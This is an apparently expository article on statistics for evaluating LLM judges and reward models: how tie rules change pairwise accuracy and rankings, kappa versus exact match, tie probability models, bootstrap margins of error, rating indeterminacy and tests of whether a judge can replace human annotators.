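WMT sets a common formula for translation metrics, but no one sets one for LLM judges and reward models, so the formula varies from paper to paper. Most papers report some form of pairwise accuracy, and four versions are common. The table shows all four for three evaluators of the six answers: the original judge, the evaluator with the correct order and no ties, and the two-level judge that gives u a 1 and every other answer a 2.

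| Rule | Formula | Original judge | Correct order, no ties | Two-level judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every tied pair | C / (C + D) | 10/10 = 100% | 12/12 = 100% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Half credit for the evaluator's ties | (C + ½T_m) / (C + D + T_m) | 11/12 = 92% | 12/12 = 100% | 8/12 = 67% |
| Count the evaluator's ties as wrong | C / (C + D + T_m) | 10/12 = 83% | 12/12 = 100% | 4/12 = 33% |
| Three-way accuracy | (C + T_hm) / all pairs | 12/15 = 80% | 12/15 = 80% | 6/15 = 40% |

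The original judge never prefers a worse answer, but its accuracy ranges from 80% to 100% depending on how ties are treated. The first three rules exclude pairs that are tied in the reference, so only three-way accuracy penalizes the evaluator that produces no ties. Accuracy with every tie dropped carries the same information as gamma and also gives the two-level judge a perfect score.

Two numbers are enough to convert results between the first three rules. Let t be the share of the reference's ordered pairs that the evaluator ties, and let a be its accuracy on the rest. Dropping ties gives a, half credit gives a(1 − t) + t/2, and counting ties as wrong gives a(1 − t). A judge that ties a fifth of the pairs and is 80% accurate on the rest scores 80%, 74% and 64%, respectively. A second judge that never ties and is 75% accurate scores 75% under all three rules, so it scores lower than the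 first judge only when ties are dropped.

The right way to score ties depends on what the developer does with tied pairs. If the developer has to pick one of the two answers, half credit gives the expected result. If the judge is labelling training data and the developer discards tied pairs, a measures the quality of the labels and t measures how much data is lost. Counting ties as wrong makes sense only if a tie is as harmful as a reversal.

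### MT-Bench and an audit of 21 judges

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (Zheng et al., 2023) reported agreement in two ways. The first method included ties, counted matching ties as agreement, and treated a judge's verdict as a tie if it changed when the two answers swapped places. GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66% of these votes, and the experts agreed with each other on 63%. The second method kept only votes with a winner, which raised the two figures to 85% and 81%. The well-known result that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time comes from the second method. Random guessing would score 33% under the first method and 50% under the second.

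Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran a much larger audit, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. They used MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness. Their "exact match" excludes pairs that people rated as ties and counts a judge's tie on any other pair as a mismatch. On MT-Bench, exact match was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than Cohen's kappa for every judge.

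Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between exact match and kappa to kappa's correction for chance. They describe MT-Bench as having a balanced mix of wins for A, wins for B and ties, which puts chance agreement at about one third. But at that rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77, not the reported 0.51. The reported kappa probably includes the pairs that people tied. If so, part of the gap arises because the two statistics are computed on different sets of pairs.

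A hypothetical example illustrates how large this effect can be. Suppose people prefer A in 40 pairs, prefer B in 40 and rate the other 20 as ties. The judge never declares a tie. It agrees with people on 68 of the 80 pairs where they have a preference, and it chooses A in 10 of the tied pairs and B in the other 10.

| Pairs included | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 80 with a winner | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
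| All 100 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Exact match is 0.85 and kappa on all pairs is 0.47, close to the real results. Correcting for chance accounts for 15 points of the 38-point difference, and adding back the tied pairs accounts for the other 23.

Results from the other two benchmarks, where every pair has a winner, support this reading. When two outcomes are equally common, kappa is 2p − 1 for an accuracy of p, so correcting for chance should lower the score by 1 − p. That predicts an average gap between accuracy and kappa of 9 points on RewardBench and 21 on JudgeBench, and Norman and colleagues found about 10 and 24. On MT-Bench it predicts 17 points, but the average gap was 39.

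The choice of statistic also affects the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 ranks sixth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench by exact match and thirteenth by kappa. The differences between neighbouring judges are small, so chance may explain some of this drop. Norman and colleagues recommend a five-step validation procedure that makes a chance-corrected statistic the main result. None of the steps includes reporting the tie rule, and without it a reader cannot tell what the kappa measures.

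### Dropping the evaluator's ties or counting them as wrong

*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reward models that score generated videos, gives the clearest evidence of how the tie rule affects rankings. It has 8,000 pairs, each pairing a generated video with a worse version of it. Some of the worse versions play the same frames in a shuffled order, for example, and others come from a weaker video generator. Because the construction determines which video is better, the reference has no ties. Human raters agreed with the reference on 347 of 360 sampled pairs.

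Li and colleagues count a reward model's ties as wrong in their main results and exclude them in an appendix. The table gives both results, with ranks in brackets. The half-credit column is the score with ties counted as wrong plus half the tie rate.

| Reward model | Pairs it ties | Ties wrong | Half credit | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0% | 73.3% (1) | 73% | 73.6% (1) |
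| PickScore | 0% | 69.7% (2) | 70% | 69.7% (5) |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 2% | 68.4% (3) | 69% | 69.8% (4) |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 2% | 68.1% (4) | 69% | 69.5% (6) |
| VideoScore v1 | 7% | 66.2% (5) | 70% | 70.3% (3) |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 5% | 64.5% (6) | 67% | 67.5% (7) |
| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0% (7) | 69% | 71.3% (2) |
| VideoScore2 | 27% | 47.9% (8) | 61% | 64.8% (8) |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5% (9) | 50% | 50.7% (9) |

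Only three of the nine models keep their rank. Dropping its ties moves VisionReward from seventh to second. Giving ties half credit puts it near the middle, within about a point of four other models.

VisionReward gains so much because it ties mostly on hard pairs. The two sets of results imply that it ties more than 40% of the pairs that differ only in frame order or smoothness, where it does badly, but only about 3% of the pairs made with one of the weaker generators, where it does well. Dropping ties therefore gives it an easier test. Li and colleagues limit the effect by computing accuracy separately for each of the eight kinds of alteration and then averaging. If they had pooled all the untied pairs, VisionReward would have scored about 73.5%, level with VideoReward.

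When ties count as wrong, a score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model is worse than guessing. Li and colleagues report that six of the nine models are at or below chance on videos with shuffled frames. Two of the six, VideoScore v1 and VideoScore2, score 49.5% and 38.2% on these videos, but 55.6% and 54.0% when ties are dropped, so both rate the right video higher slightly more often than the wrong one. With half credit for ties, LiFT does no better or worse than a coin flip overall, although it scores 19.5% when ties count as wrong.

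Li and colleagues give a tie the same credit as a reversal, arguing that a tie fails to order items that people can tell apart. This is a good reason to give a tie less credit than a correct answer, but it doesn't justify treating it like a reversal unless the developer has no way to break the tie.

Most of these ties come from coarse scoring. VideoReward and PickScore each produce about 15,000 distinct scores and rarely tie, while LiFT produces only ten and ties on 61% of pairs. LiFT would tie on 26% of pairs if its scores for the two videos were independent, but the rate is higher because the videos share a prompt and most of their content.

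The same happens with general-purpose language models used as judges. When asked for a digit from 0 to 9, Qwen3-VL-8B tied on about half of a sample of 200 pairs, and GPT-4.1 tied on 17–20% of a smaller sample. Asking Qwen3-VL for two decimal places didn't help, because it used only nine distinct values. Li and colleagues instead averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each. A judge that gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40% then scores 7.4 instead of 7. Averaging reduced the tie rate to below 1% for both judges, so the choice of tie rule hardly affects them. This method works only if the developer can see the model's probabilities.

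### Benchmarks with ties in the reference

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, tested evaluators on 3,725 pairs of outputs, including text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three annotators labelled each pair as a win or a tie. In one setting, the evaluators chose A, B or tie. In the other, tied pairs were left out and the evaluators had to choose A or B. Average accuracy was 57% with ties and 67% without. Much of that difference is expected because a random guess is right a third of the time with three options and half of the time with two.

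The comparison also handles ties differently for LLM judges and reward models. The judges have to declare ties themselves, with no correction if they declare too many or too few. Reward models that output a number get the tie threshold that maximizes their accuracy, a method called tie calibration that Deutsch and colleagues proposed for translation metrics.

Jin and colleagues' own reward model, Omni-RewardModel-BT, ranks third with ties and seventh without them. Most of this drop occurs because many of the other models can't process audio, so their overall scores cover only seven of the nine tasks. On those seven tasks alone, Omni-RewardModel-BT ranks sixth with ties and seventh without. GPT-4o moves from first to second. The tie rule changes the scores by about ten points here but has little effect on the order at the top, probably because the strongest models handle ties about equally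 well.

### Half credit, and ties that are really failures

LLM judges often give several research ideas the same score. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit for ties in its benchmark of pairs and groups of four. In a pair, a tie earns 0.5. In a group of four, the evaluator earns full credit for giving the best idea the highest score, or 1/k if that idea is one of k tied for first place. A judge that gives every idea the same score therefore gets 50% on pairs and 25% on groups, the same as random guessing.

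The 1/k rule extends half credit to best-of-n. Suppose a judge scores four ideas, listed from best to worst, 8, 8, 8 and 5. It earns 1/3 for its top choice because three ideas tie for the highest score. Of the six pairs, it orders three correctly and ties three, so its half-credit accuracy is 75%. If it scored the ideas 8, 7, 7 and 7 instead, it would still order three pairs correctly and tie three, for the same 75%, but it would earn full credit for its top choice because it would always pick the best idea.

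Training a judge can also involve choosing how to count ties. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains an LLM judge to score single answers, using only pairs in which people preferred one answer. The judge scores each answer in a pair several times, and each score gets a reward based on how it compares with the scores for the other answer. One version computes the reward with the Bradley–Terry formula, so two equal scores receive 0.5. Another rewards only strict wins, so equal scores receive nothing, the same as when the rejected answer scores higher. Under the second version, the judge does better on average by guessing than by tying, as a translation metric did under the 2010 WMT formula.

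Some recorded ties are not verdicts. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), a study of Arena-Hard, instructs judges to declare a tie when uncertain, but the software also records "no preference" when it can't extract a verdict from a judge's output. Li and colleagues count missing verdicts as wrong. Each of the two UnifiedReward models failed to return a judgment on 78 pairs. They also found that with too many video frames, LiFT's prompt exceeds the length the model can handle and every video gets the top score, which looks like a tie. A developer can fix a technical fault like that, but only if the report separates failures from real ties.

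Rao and Callison-Burch found the same inconsistency in their survey of 24 papers. Papers that use graded scores tend to report several rank correlations together, while papers that use yes-or-no or pairwise verdicts tend to report accuracy, win rates, F1 or kappa. The treatment of ties, refusals and unreadable outputs follows no such pattern; some papers exclude them and others count them as one of the valid verdicts. Two papers can therefore report "agreement with humans" on the same data but measure it differently.

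### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 uses prompts with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. Malik and colleagues compare score gaps on these prompts instead of looking for equal scores, and combine two tests into one weighted score. A reward model passes the first test if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and the second if the gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones.

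Suppose a reward model scores three correct colors of the rainbow and two wrong ones:

| | Red | Green | Blue | Brown | Pink | Smallest gap between correct and wrong | Spread among correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Model 3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Model 1 passes both tests. Model 2 passes only the first, because the gap between its scores for red and blue is larger than the gap between its scores for blue and brown. Model 3 fails both, because it scores brown above blue. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten, or adding five to each, changes none of these results. The method therefore needs no threshold and works for reward models with very different scales. It also works for judges that give tied scores. For example, a judge that gives every correct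 color a 9 and every wrong color a 3 passes both tests.

All three models would pick red in best-of-n, so the differences between them wouldn't matter for these five answers. They could matter in reinforcement learning, where the size of each gap counts, and training with model 2 could lead a language model to say "red" every time. Malik and colleagues designed the second test so that the signal towards correct answers would be stronger than the signal towards one particular correct answer.

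The tests are strict because one badly scored answer is enough to fail a prompt. Adding correct answers can only widen the spread, and adding answers of either kind can only narrow the smallest gap. Ties scores differ considerably from overall scores. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average of any reward model on RewardBench 2 but scored 81.2 on Ties, while LMUnit-llama3.1-70b had the best Ties score among the leading models, at 90.6. A smaller Skywork model scored above 92 on both safety and staying on topic but only 67.4 on Ties.

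### Turning score gaps into tie probabilities

A tie threshold treats a score gap just below it as a certain tie and one just above it as a certain win. Two older statistical models replace this cut-off with a tie probability that falls gradually as the gap grows. Both extend the Bradley–Terry formula with one parameter that controls how common ties are. Below, d is the score of A minus the score of B.

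P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published the first in 1967. In their model, a rater perceives the gap between A and B with some random error and declares a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold, η. This gives

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(η − d))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(η + d))

and the probability of a tie is whatever remains. With η = 0 there are no ties, and the model becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

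Roger Davidson proposed the second model in 1970. It gives each of the three outcomes a weight: e^(d/2) for a win by A, e^(−d/2) for a win by B, and a constant ν for a tie. The probability of each outcome is its weight divided by the total, so

P(tie) = ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

Among pairs that don't tie, A and B win at the rates given by the Bradley–Terry formula, unlike in the Rao–Kupper model.

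The table uses η = 0.69 and ν = 1 so that both models give a one-third chance of a tie when the scores are equal.

| Gap d | Rao–Kupper: A wins | Rao–Kupper: tie | Davidson: A wins | Davidson: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 58% | 27% | 51% | 31% |
| 2 | 79% | 15% | 67% | 24% |
| 4 | 96% | 3% | 87% | 12% |

As the gap between two answers' scores grows, the probability of a tie falls faster in the Rao–Kupper model than in the Davidson model. Which model fits better depends on how often people judge answers to be tied when the reward model scores them far apart. A developer can check by fitting both models to the same labels.

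The developer trains a reward model with either formula by maximizing the probability of the outcomes people recorded, including ties. A tie is most likely when the scores are equal, so training on a tied pair moves its two scores closer together. Li and colleagues train their two video reward models with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows for ties.

Researchers can also use the formulas to evaluate an existing reward model, usually by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome people chose. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, a reward model that leaves a gap of 1 on a tied pair gives the tie a 31% chance. One that leaves a gap of 4 gives it 12% and so receives a larger penalty. Three-way accuracy with no threshold would count both equally as missed ties.

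Converting these probabilities back into verdicts can reintroduce the old problem. In Davidson's model, a tie is the most likely outcome only if the gap is smaller than 2 ln ν. With ν = 1 that limit is zero, so a developer who always takes the most likely outcome would never predict a tie, even if a large share of the pairs are tied. With ν = 2 the limit is 1.39, and the model behaves like an evaluator with a fixed threshold.

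In both models, the probability of a tie also depends only on the score gap and the fixed parameter. The Arena votes that Tang and colleagues analysed cast doubt on this, because draws depended more on the question than on how close the two chatbots' ratings were. Those ratings were for whole systems, so scores of single answers might predict ties better. But if easy questions produce more ties at the same score gap, one parameter for all prompts will predict too few ties on easy questions and too many on hard ones. Neither formula changes the order of the scores, so applying one to an already trained reward model won't change its best-of-n choices.

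### Sampling error

Many of the differences between evaluators are small enough to be due to chance, and comparing answers in pairs makes them look more certain than they are. For example, a test with 100 prompts and ten answers to each produces 45 pairs per prompt, or 4,500 in total. If an evaluator were right on 70% of the pairs and the pairs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be ±1.3 points. If the evaluator instead got either all of a prompt's pairs right or all of them wrong, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the margin would be ±9 points.

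Real data lie between these extremes. A standard approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between results on two pairs from the same prompt. Even a low correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance by 5.4 and widens the margin to ±3.1 points.

The cluster bootstrap estimates the margin without a formula for the correlation. With the prompt as the unit, it has four steps:

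1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the 100 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep every answer, rating and pair that belongs to each drawn prompt.
3. Recompute the statistic from the beginning, including the chance term of kappa and any tie threshold fitted to the same data.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

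To compare two evaluators, the developer computes each one's agreement statistic on every resample and records the difference. This is more precise than checking whether their two ranges overlap, because a resample with many hard prompts lowers both statistics. If the range of differences includes zero, the test hasn't shown which evaluator is better.

Resampling whole prompts also captures how much the tie rate varies between them. A question on which all ten answers are correct contributes 45 reference ties at once. When prompts form larger groups, such as several questions about the same document, the group is the unit to resample. In *IsoVRBench*, several altered videos can come from the same original. Li and colleagues split their data into training and test sets by prompt, and the same grouping would suit a bootstrap.

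In their audit, Norman and colleagues report kappas without confidence intervals. The 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie within 13.5 points of each other, so judges next to each other in the ranking differ by less than one point on average. The margin of error for one kappa would be about ±3 points even if all 2,391 comparisons were independent, which they are not, because MT-Bench has only 80 questions. Differences between judges are more precise than the separate kappas because all the judges saw the same comparisons, but the order of neighbouring judges probably still means little.

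### What to report

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend that papers state the judgment scale, the treatment of ties and abstentions, the share of cases covered and the level of aggregation. They also recommend printing the full table of verdicts next to any single coefficient. The level of aggregation can matter as much as the tie rule. In one of their examples, a judge has a kappa of 0.9 on an easy criterion that most answers meet and 0.2 on a hard one that few meet. Pooling all the verdicts gives a kappa of about 0.85, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55.

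For comparisons between answers, a reader who has the five pair counts can compute all four accuracy rules, every version of Kendall's tau and the kappas for pairwise verdicts, provided the pairs are pooled. Statistics that average over prompts require the counts for each prompt. It also helps to state the tie rates of both the evaluator and the reference directly, so readers can immediately see how much the choice of rule could matter. Where the reference has no ties, accuracy and the evaluator's tie rate are enough to convert between the first three rules, as the *IsoVRBench* results show.

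A complete report on the original judge of the six answers would fit in a few lines. The judge and the reference both scored in whole numbers from 1 to 3, and all 15 pairs came from one prompt. The reference tied three pairs (20%) and the judge tied four (27%). The counts were C = 10, D = 0, T_h = 1, T_m = 2 and T_hm = 2, with no missing or unreadable verdicts. Half-credit accuracy was 92%. One prompt is not enough to estimate a margin of error.

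## Experiments that choose a judge by its agreement score

Reporting all the pair counts doesn't settle which statistic to use when choosing a judge. A direct way to find out is to use each statistic to choose a judge from the same group, then compare how well the chosen judges do the job. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment with nine commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of their paper on the standard validation procedure. The judges chosen using the usual statistics performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using a method that lets raters give more than one answer.

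### Forced choices and response sets

Some items have more than one reasonable rating, which Guerdan and colleagues call rating indeterminacy. For example, a rater judging whether a remark is toxic may see only the remark and be unable to tell whether it was an insult between strangers or a joke between friends. The instructions may also define "toxic" too loosely to determine the rating, or raters may understand the instructions and still disagree.

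Forced-choice ratings, such as those from the yes-or-no toxicity form, don't show when a rater finds more than one option reasonable. In a response-set rating, the rater marks every option that seems reasonable, so the answer to a yes-or-no question can be only Yes, only No, or both.

Suppose two groups of 100 people rate whether an output is toxic, and everyone who finds both Yes and No reasonable chooses No when forced to pick.

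| | Only Yes | Only No | Both | Forced choice | Find Yes reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30 Yes, 70 No | 30% |
| Second group | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 Yes, 70 No | 70% |

The two groups' forced choices are identical. But a developer who blocks any output that at least half of the raters could reasonably call toxic should block this output for the second group and not for the first. Collecting more forced choices would only measure the 30–70 split more precisely.

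Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning every view a rater can hold has its own option. The proof compares the number of unknowns with the number of observations. A yes-or-no task has three unknown shares (only Yes, only No and both) but two observed ones, so many mixtures fit the same data. The two groups show that this is true even if the developer knows how undecided raters choose.

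A "Maybe" or Tie option meets this condition only if the instructions define it clearly. Without a Tie option, an even split between A and B could mean that all raters found the answers equally good, or that half strongly preferred A and half strongly preferred B. A judge that calls the pair a tie matches every rater's opinion in the first case but no rater's opinion in the second.

If the data contain only forced choices, the missing information can be expressed as one number. Guerdan and colleagues define β as the probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. If f is the share who chose Yes, then

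share who find Yes reasonable = f + β(1 − f)

The first group has β = 0. In the second group, 40 of the 70 people who chose No also found Yes reasonable, so β is 0.57 and the formula gives 0.30 + 0.57 × 0.70 = 0.70.

### Comparing whole distributions of ratings

Developers usually calculate a judge's hit rate, kappa and alpha from one label per item. The hit rate is the share of items on which the judge's most common label matches the most common human label. It is the same whether people split 51–49 or 100–0.

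Distributional measures compare the shares instead. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from people to the judge is

KL = Σ h × ln(h / j)

where h is the share of people who choose an option, j is the share of the judge's repeated answers that choose it, and the sum runs over all options. It is zero if the shares match, and it grows quickly if the judge almost never gives an answer that many people give. Swapping h and j gives a different measure, which mainly penalizes a judge for giving answers that people rarely give. The Jensen–Shannon divergence treats both sides alike by measuring each one's KL divergence from their average and taking the mean of the two results.

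The table compares three judges on an item that 60% of people rate No and 40% rate Yes.

| Judge's answers | Matches the human majority | KL from people to judge | KL from judge to people | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% No, 55% Yes | no | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 90% No, 10% Yes | yes | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 100% No | yes | infinite | 0.51 | 0.16 |

The first judge is closest to the human ratings by every distributional measure, but it is the only one that misses under hit rate. The infinite KL divergence is a practical problem because a judge may well give the same answer every time. Software for KL divergence therefore has to replace zeros with small positive numbers, and the choice of number affects the result. Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't need this replacement because it is always finite.

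Developers can also train a judge so that the distribution of its verdicts is closer to that of the human ratings, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*.

Distributional measures computed from forced choices still can't detect undecided raters. Suppose a developer blocks an output if more than half of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label, and two judges rate the same output.

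| | Choose Yes when forced | β | Find Yes reasonable | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 0.30 | 58% | block |
| Judge 1 | 40% | 0 | 40% | allow |
| Judge 2 | 20% | 0.50 | 60% | block |

Both judges mostly choose No, as people do, so their hit rates are equal. KL divergence is 0 for judge 1 and 0.10 for judge 2, so choosing by KL selects judge 1, which makes the wrong decision. The squared error in the share who find Yes reasonable is 0.032 for judge 1 and 0.0004 for judge 2, which correctly ranks judge 2 first. Guerdan and colleagues prefer to measure agreement by this squared error, summed over the options and averaged over the items.

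They also prove that such reversals are always possible unless the two measures rank judges identically on every item. A forced-choice measure and a response-set measure rarely meet that condition, because the response sets can change while the forced choices stay the same.

### The judge-selection experiment

The 11 tasks included judging toxicity, whether one sentence follows from another, and the relevance, coherence, factual consistency and fluency of summaries. Every item had at least three human ratings, and items in some of the sentence tasks had 100. The judges included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Guerdan and colleagues gave each judge a forced-choice prompt and a response-set prompt and sampled ten answers per item to estimate both distributions.

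The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate people's response sets. They chose a value of β for each task, applied it to every item in that task, and repeated the analysis for a range of values. They based the range on the judges' β values, which they could estimate because the judges had given both forced choices and response sets.

Each agreement statistic was then used to select the judge that scored best on it. The statistics included hit rate, Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha, KL divergence in both directions, Jensen–Shannon divergence and squared error on response sets, but not tau-b or any other rank correlation.

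Guerdan and colleagues tested the chosen judges on two uses. In content filtering, a judge blocks an output if its probability of rating the positive option as reasonable is above a threshold, and its score is the share of outputs on which it makes the same decision as people. In prevalence estimation, the judge estimates how common a property is, such as toxicity in a model's outputs, and its error is the difference between its estimate and the one from human ratings. For pairwise comparisons, the same calculation estimates how often one model beats another.

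The best judge for estimating prevalence may not be the best judge for filtering. If a judge wrongly blocks ten of 100 outputs and wrongly allows ten others, its estimate of prevalence is exactly right but 20% of its filtering decisions are wrong.

For each statistic, the researchers measured how much worse its chosen judge did than the best available judge for that use. This loss is a form of regret in which the choice is between judges instead of answers. They averaged it over the tasks and over many blocking thresholds.

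### Which statistics picked good judges

The judges resolved doubtful cases very differently. On the fluency of summaries, their estimated β ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. Two judges that made the same forced choices could therefore differ considerably in which summaries they would rate as acceptable.

Choosing judges by squared error on response sets gave the best judges at every value of β for people. KL divergence from people to the judge did best among the forced-choice statistics. It came close to squared error until β for people reached about 0.2 to 0.3, and then fell behind. Choosing by statistics that use one label per item, such as kappa and alpha, gave worse judges even when β for people was small.

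The direction of KL divergence mattered. On summary fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on KL from the judge to people, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the error, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. People's β was zero in this comparison, so the extra error didn't depend on simulated human doubt. In other cases the choice of statistic did no harm. On one of the sentence tasks, also with β at zero, the judge with the highest Cohen's kappa also had the lowest estimation error.

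It is less clear which divergence to use when only forced choices are available. The paper's code repository, which Guerdan maintains under the name lguerdan, recommends Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL. The case for keeping the full distribution of ratings is therefore stronger than the case for either divergence.

Squared error did better partly because of the experiment's design. The same simulated response sets determined both the squared error and the correct filtering decisions, so squared error reflected information that the other measures lacked. Its lead shows how much worse the choice of judge can be without that information, not that squared error is a better formula than, say, absolute error. The filtering test also used the judges' response-set answers, whereas kappa and alpha were computed from their answers to a different prompt. A developer who plans to run a judge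 with a forced-choice prompt might lose less by relying on kappa or alpha.

The researchers also estimated the link between forced choices and response sets from only 100 items with both kinds of rating, then applied it to the rest. The judges picked this way were almost as good as those picked with complete knowledge. But the human response sets were simulated throughout, so the 100 double ratings were simulated too. Real raters may be more doubtful about some items than others, which would make a single value of β per task less accurate.

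Hasty human ratings may be good enough for choosing a judge. Random errors in people's response sets add about the same amount to every judge's squared error, so they tend not to change the ranking. But errors that move the human ratings closer to one judge's ratings can change it.

A developer who can't collect new ratings can still repeat the ranking under several plausible values of β. If the same judge ranks first each time, the missing information doesn't affect the choice. If the top judge changes, a small set of double ratings is probably worth collecting.

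These results apply to filtering and to estimating rates on tasks with a fixed list of options. Guerdan and colleagues did not cover scores from 1 to 100, and they did not use the judges to choose among several answers to one prompt or to train a policy.

### Human disagreement as a limit on agreement

Disagreement among people also limits how high an agreement score can be. If three of five people label an item "yes" and two label it "no", a judge that gives one label can match at most 60% of them. The best possible score on a whole data set is the share of people who chose the majority label, averaged over all items.

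Using the majority label as the reference raises that limit to 100%, but the majority may change from one panel to another. If 60% of all potential raters favour "yes", a panel of five will have a majority for "no" about 32% of the time. Some of a judge's apparent errors would therefore disappear with a different panel.

In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) show how this disagreement can make a judge look as reliable as people. In MNLI, one of their data sets, each item has five human labels for whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They sampled 20 answers per item from Claude 3 Sonnet and compared the most common one with the most common human label. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for all the items and for items grouped by how much people agreed.

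| Items | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all items, the judge agrees with the human majority slightly better than people agree with each other. But on the items where people were unanimous, it gives a different label 11% of the time. On SNLI, a similar data set, overall alpha is 0.68 among people and 0.63 for the judge, but the judge gives a different label on 20% of the unanimous items.

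The alphas among people in the lower rows follow almost entirely from how the groups were formed. If four of five people agree, six of the ten pairs of raters match. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, so alpha is about (0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.40. The unanimous group has an alpha of 1 by construction. So it is unsurprising that the judge trails people in one group and leads them in the others. The comparison also favors the judge because a majority of 20 answers and a majority of five people are both steadier than single ratings. The judge's error rate on the unanimous items is more useful, since human disagreement can't explain those errors.

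Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a labeller that answers at random. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, a random third label always matches one of them, so on disputed items alone the random labeller agrees with people more than they agree with each other. Over a whole data set with two equally common labels, it matches each person half of the time, which is more than they match each other only if they disagree on more than half of the items. This is most likely when a test set consists mainly of hard cases.

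Chance-corrected coefficients are also limited here because they come from studies of human raters, whose errors are often random and change when they repeat the task, while LLM judges tend to repeat the same errors. Claude 3 Sonnet's repeated labels on MNLI had an alpha of 0.96 with each other, even with sampling settings that encouraged varied answers. Averaging more of a judge's answers can't remove an error that it makes every time.

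Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for items with different levels of human certainty. For matters of perception, such as a text's readability, they propose a version of Jensen–Shannon divergence, because people can reasonably give different ratings.

How much weight disputed items deserve depends on the decision. If two answers divide raters evenly, either choice pleases about half of them, so a mistake matters little on average, much as with a tie in the reference. Disputed items matter more when filtering. A developer may want to block an output that only 20% of people find threatening, but a judge that learns to predict the majority would let it through, and a test that dropped disputed items would not detect the problem.

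### The alternative annotator test

A developer with a candidate judge may want to know whether it can replace a human annotator, not how it ranks among other judges. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for this. For each human annotator, the test compares how well the judge and that annotator match the remaining annotators. It requires at least three human annotators.

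1. Set one annotator aside and keep the others as the reference.
2. On each item, measure how closely the judge and the absent annotator each match the others. For categories, this can be the share of the others who gave the same label.
3. Compute how often the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the judge. If they do equally well, the item counts for both.
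4. Test whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the annotator's rate minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance accounts for a judge being cheaper and faster than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts cost more.

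Suppose the judge matches the other annotators better than the left-out annotator does on 15 of 100 items, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. Ties count for both, so the judge's rate is 0.80 and the annotator's is 0.85. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge wins the comparison because its rate is significantly above 0.65, the annotator's rate minus the allowance. With an allowance of 0.1, it doesn't win, because 0.80 is not significantly above 0.75 with only 100 items.

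Items on which the judge and the absent annotator do equally well cancel out of the difference between their rates, which is (15 − 20)/100. They do count in the measure that Calderon and colleagues propose for ranking judges, which is the judge's rate averaged over the annotators. A second judge that did worse than the absent annotator on 19 items and equally well on the other 81 would have a rate of 0.81. It would rank above the first judge, whose rate is 0.80, even though its difference from the annotator is −0.19 instead of −0.05. The average rate depends only on how often a judge does worse than a person, so doing better earns no more credit than doing equally well.

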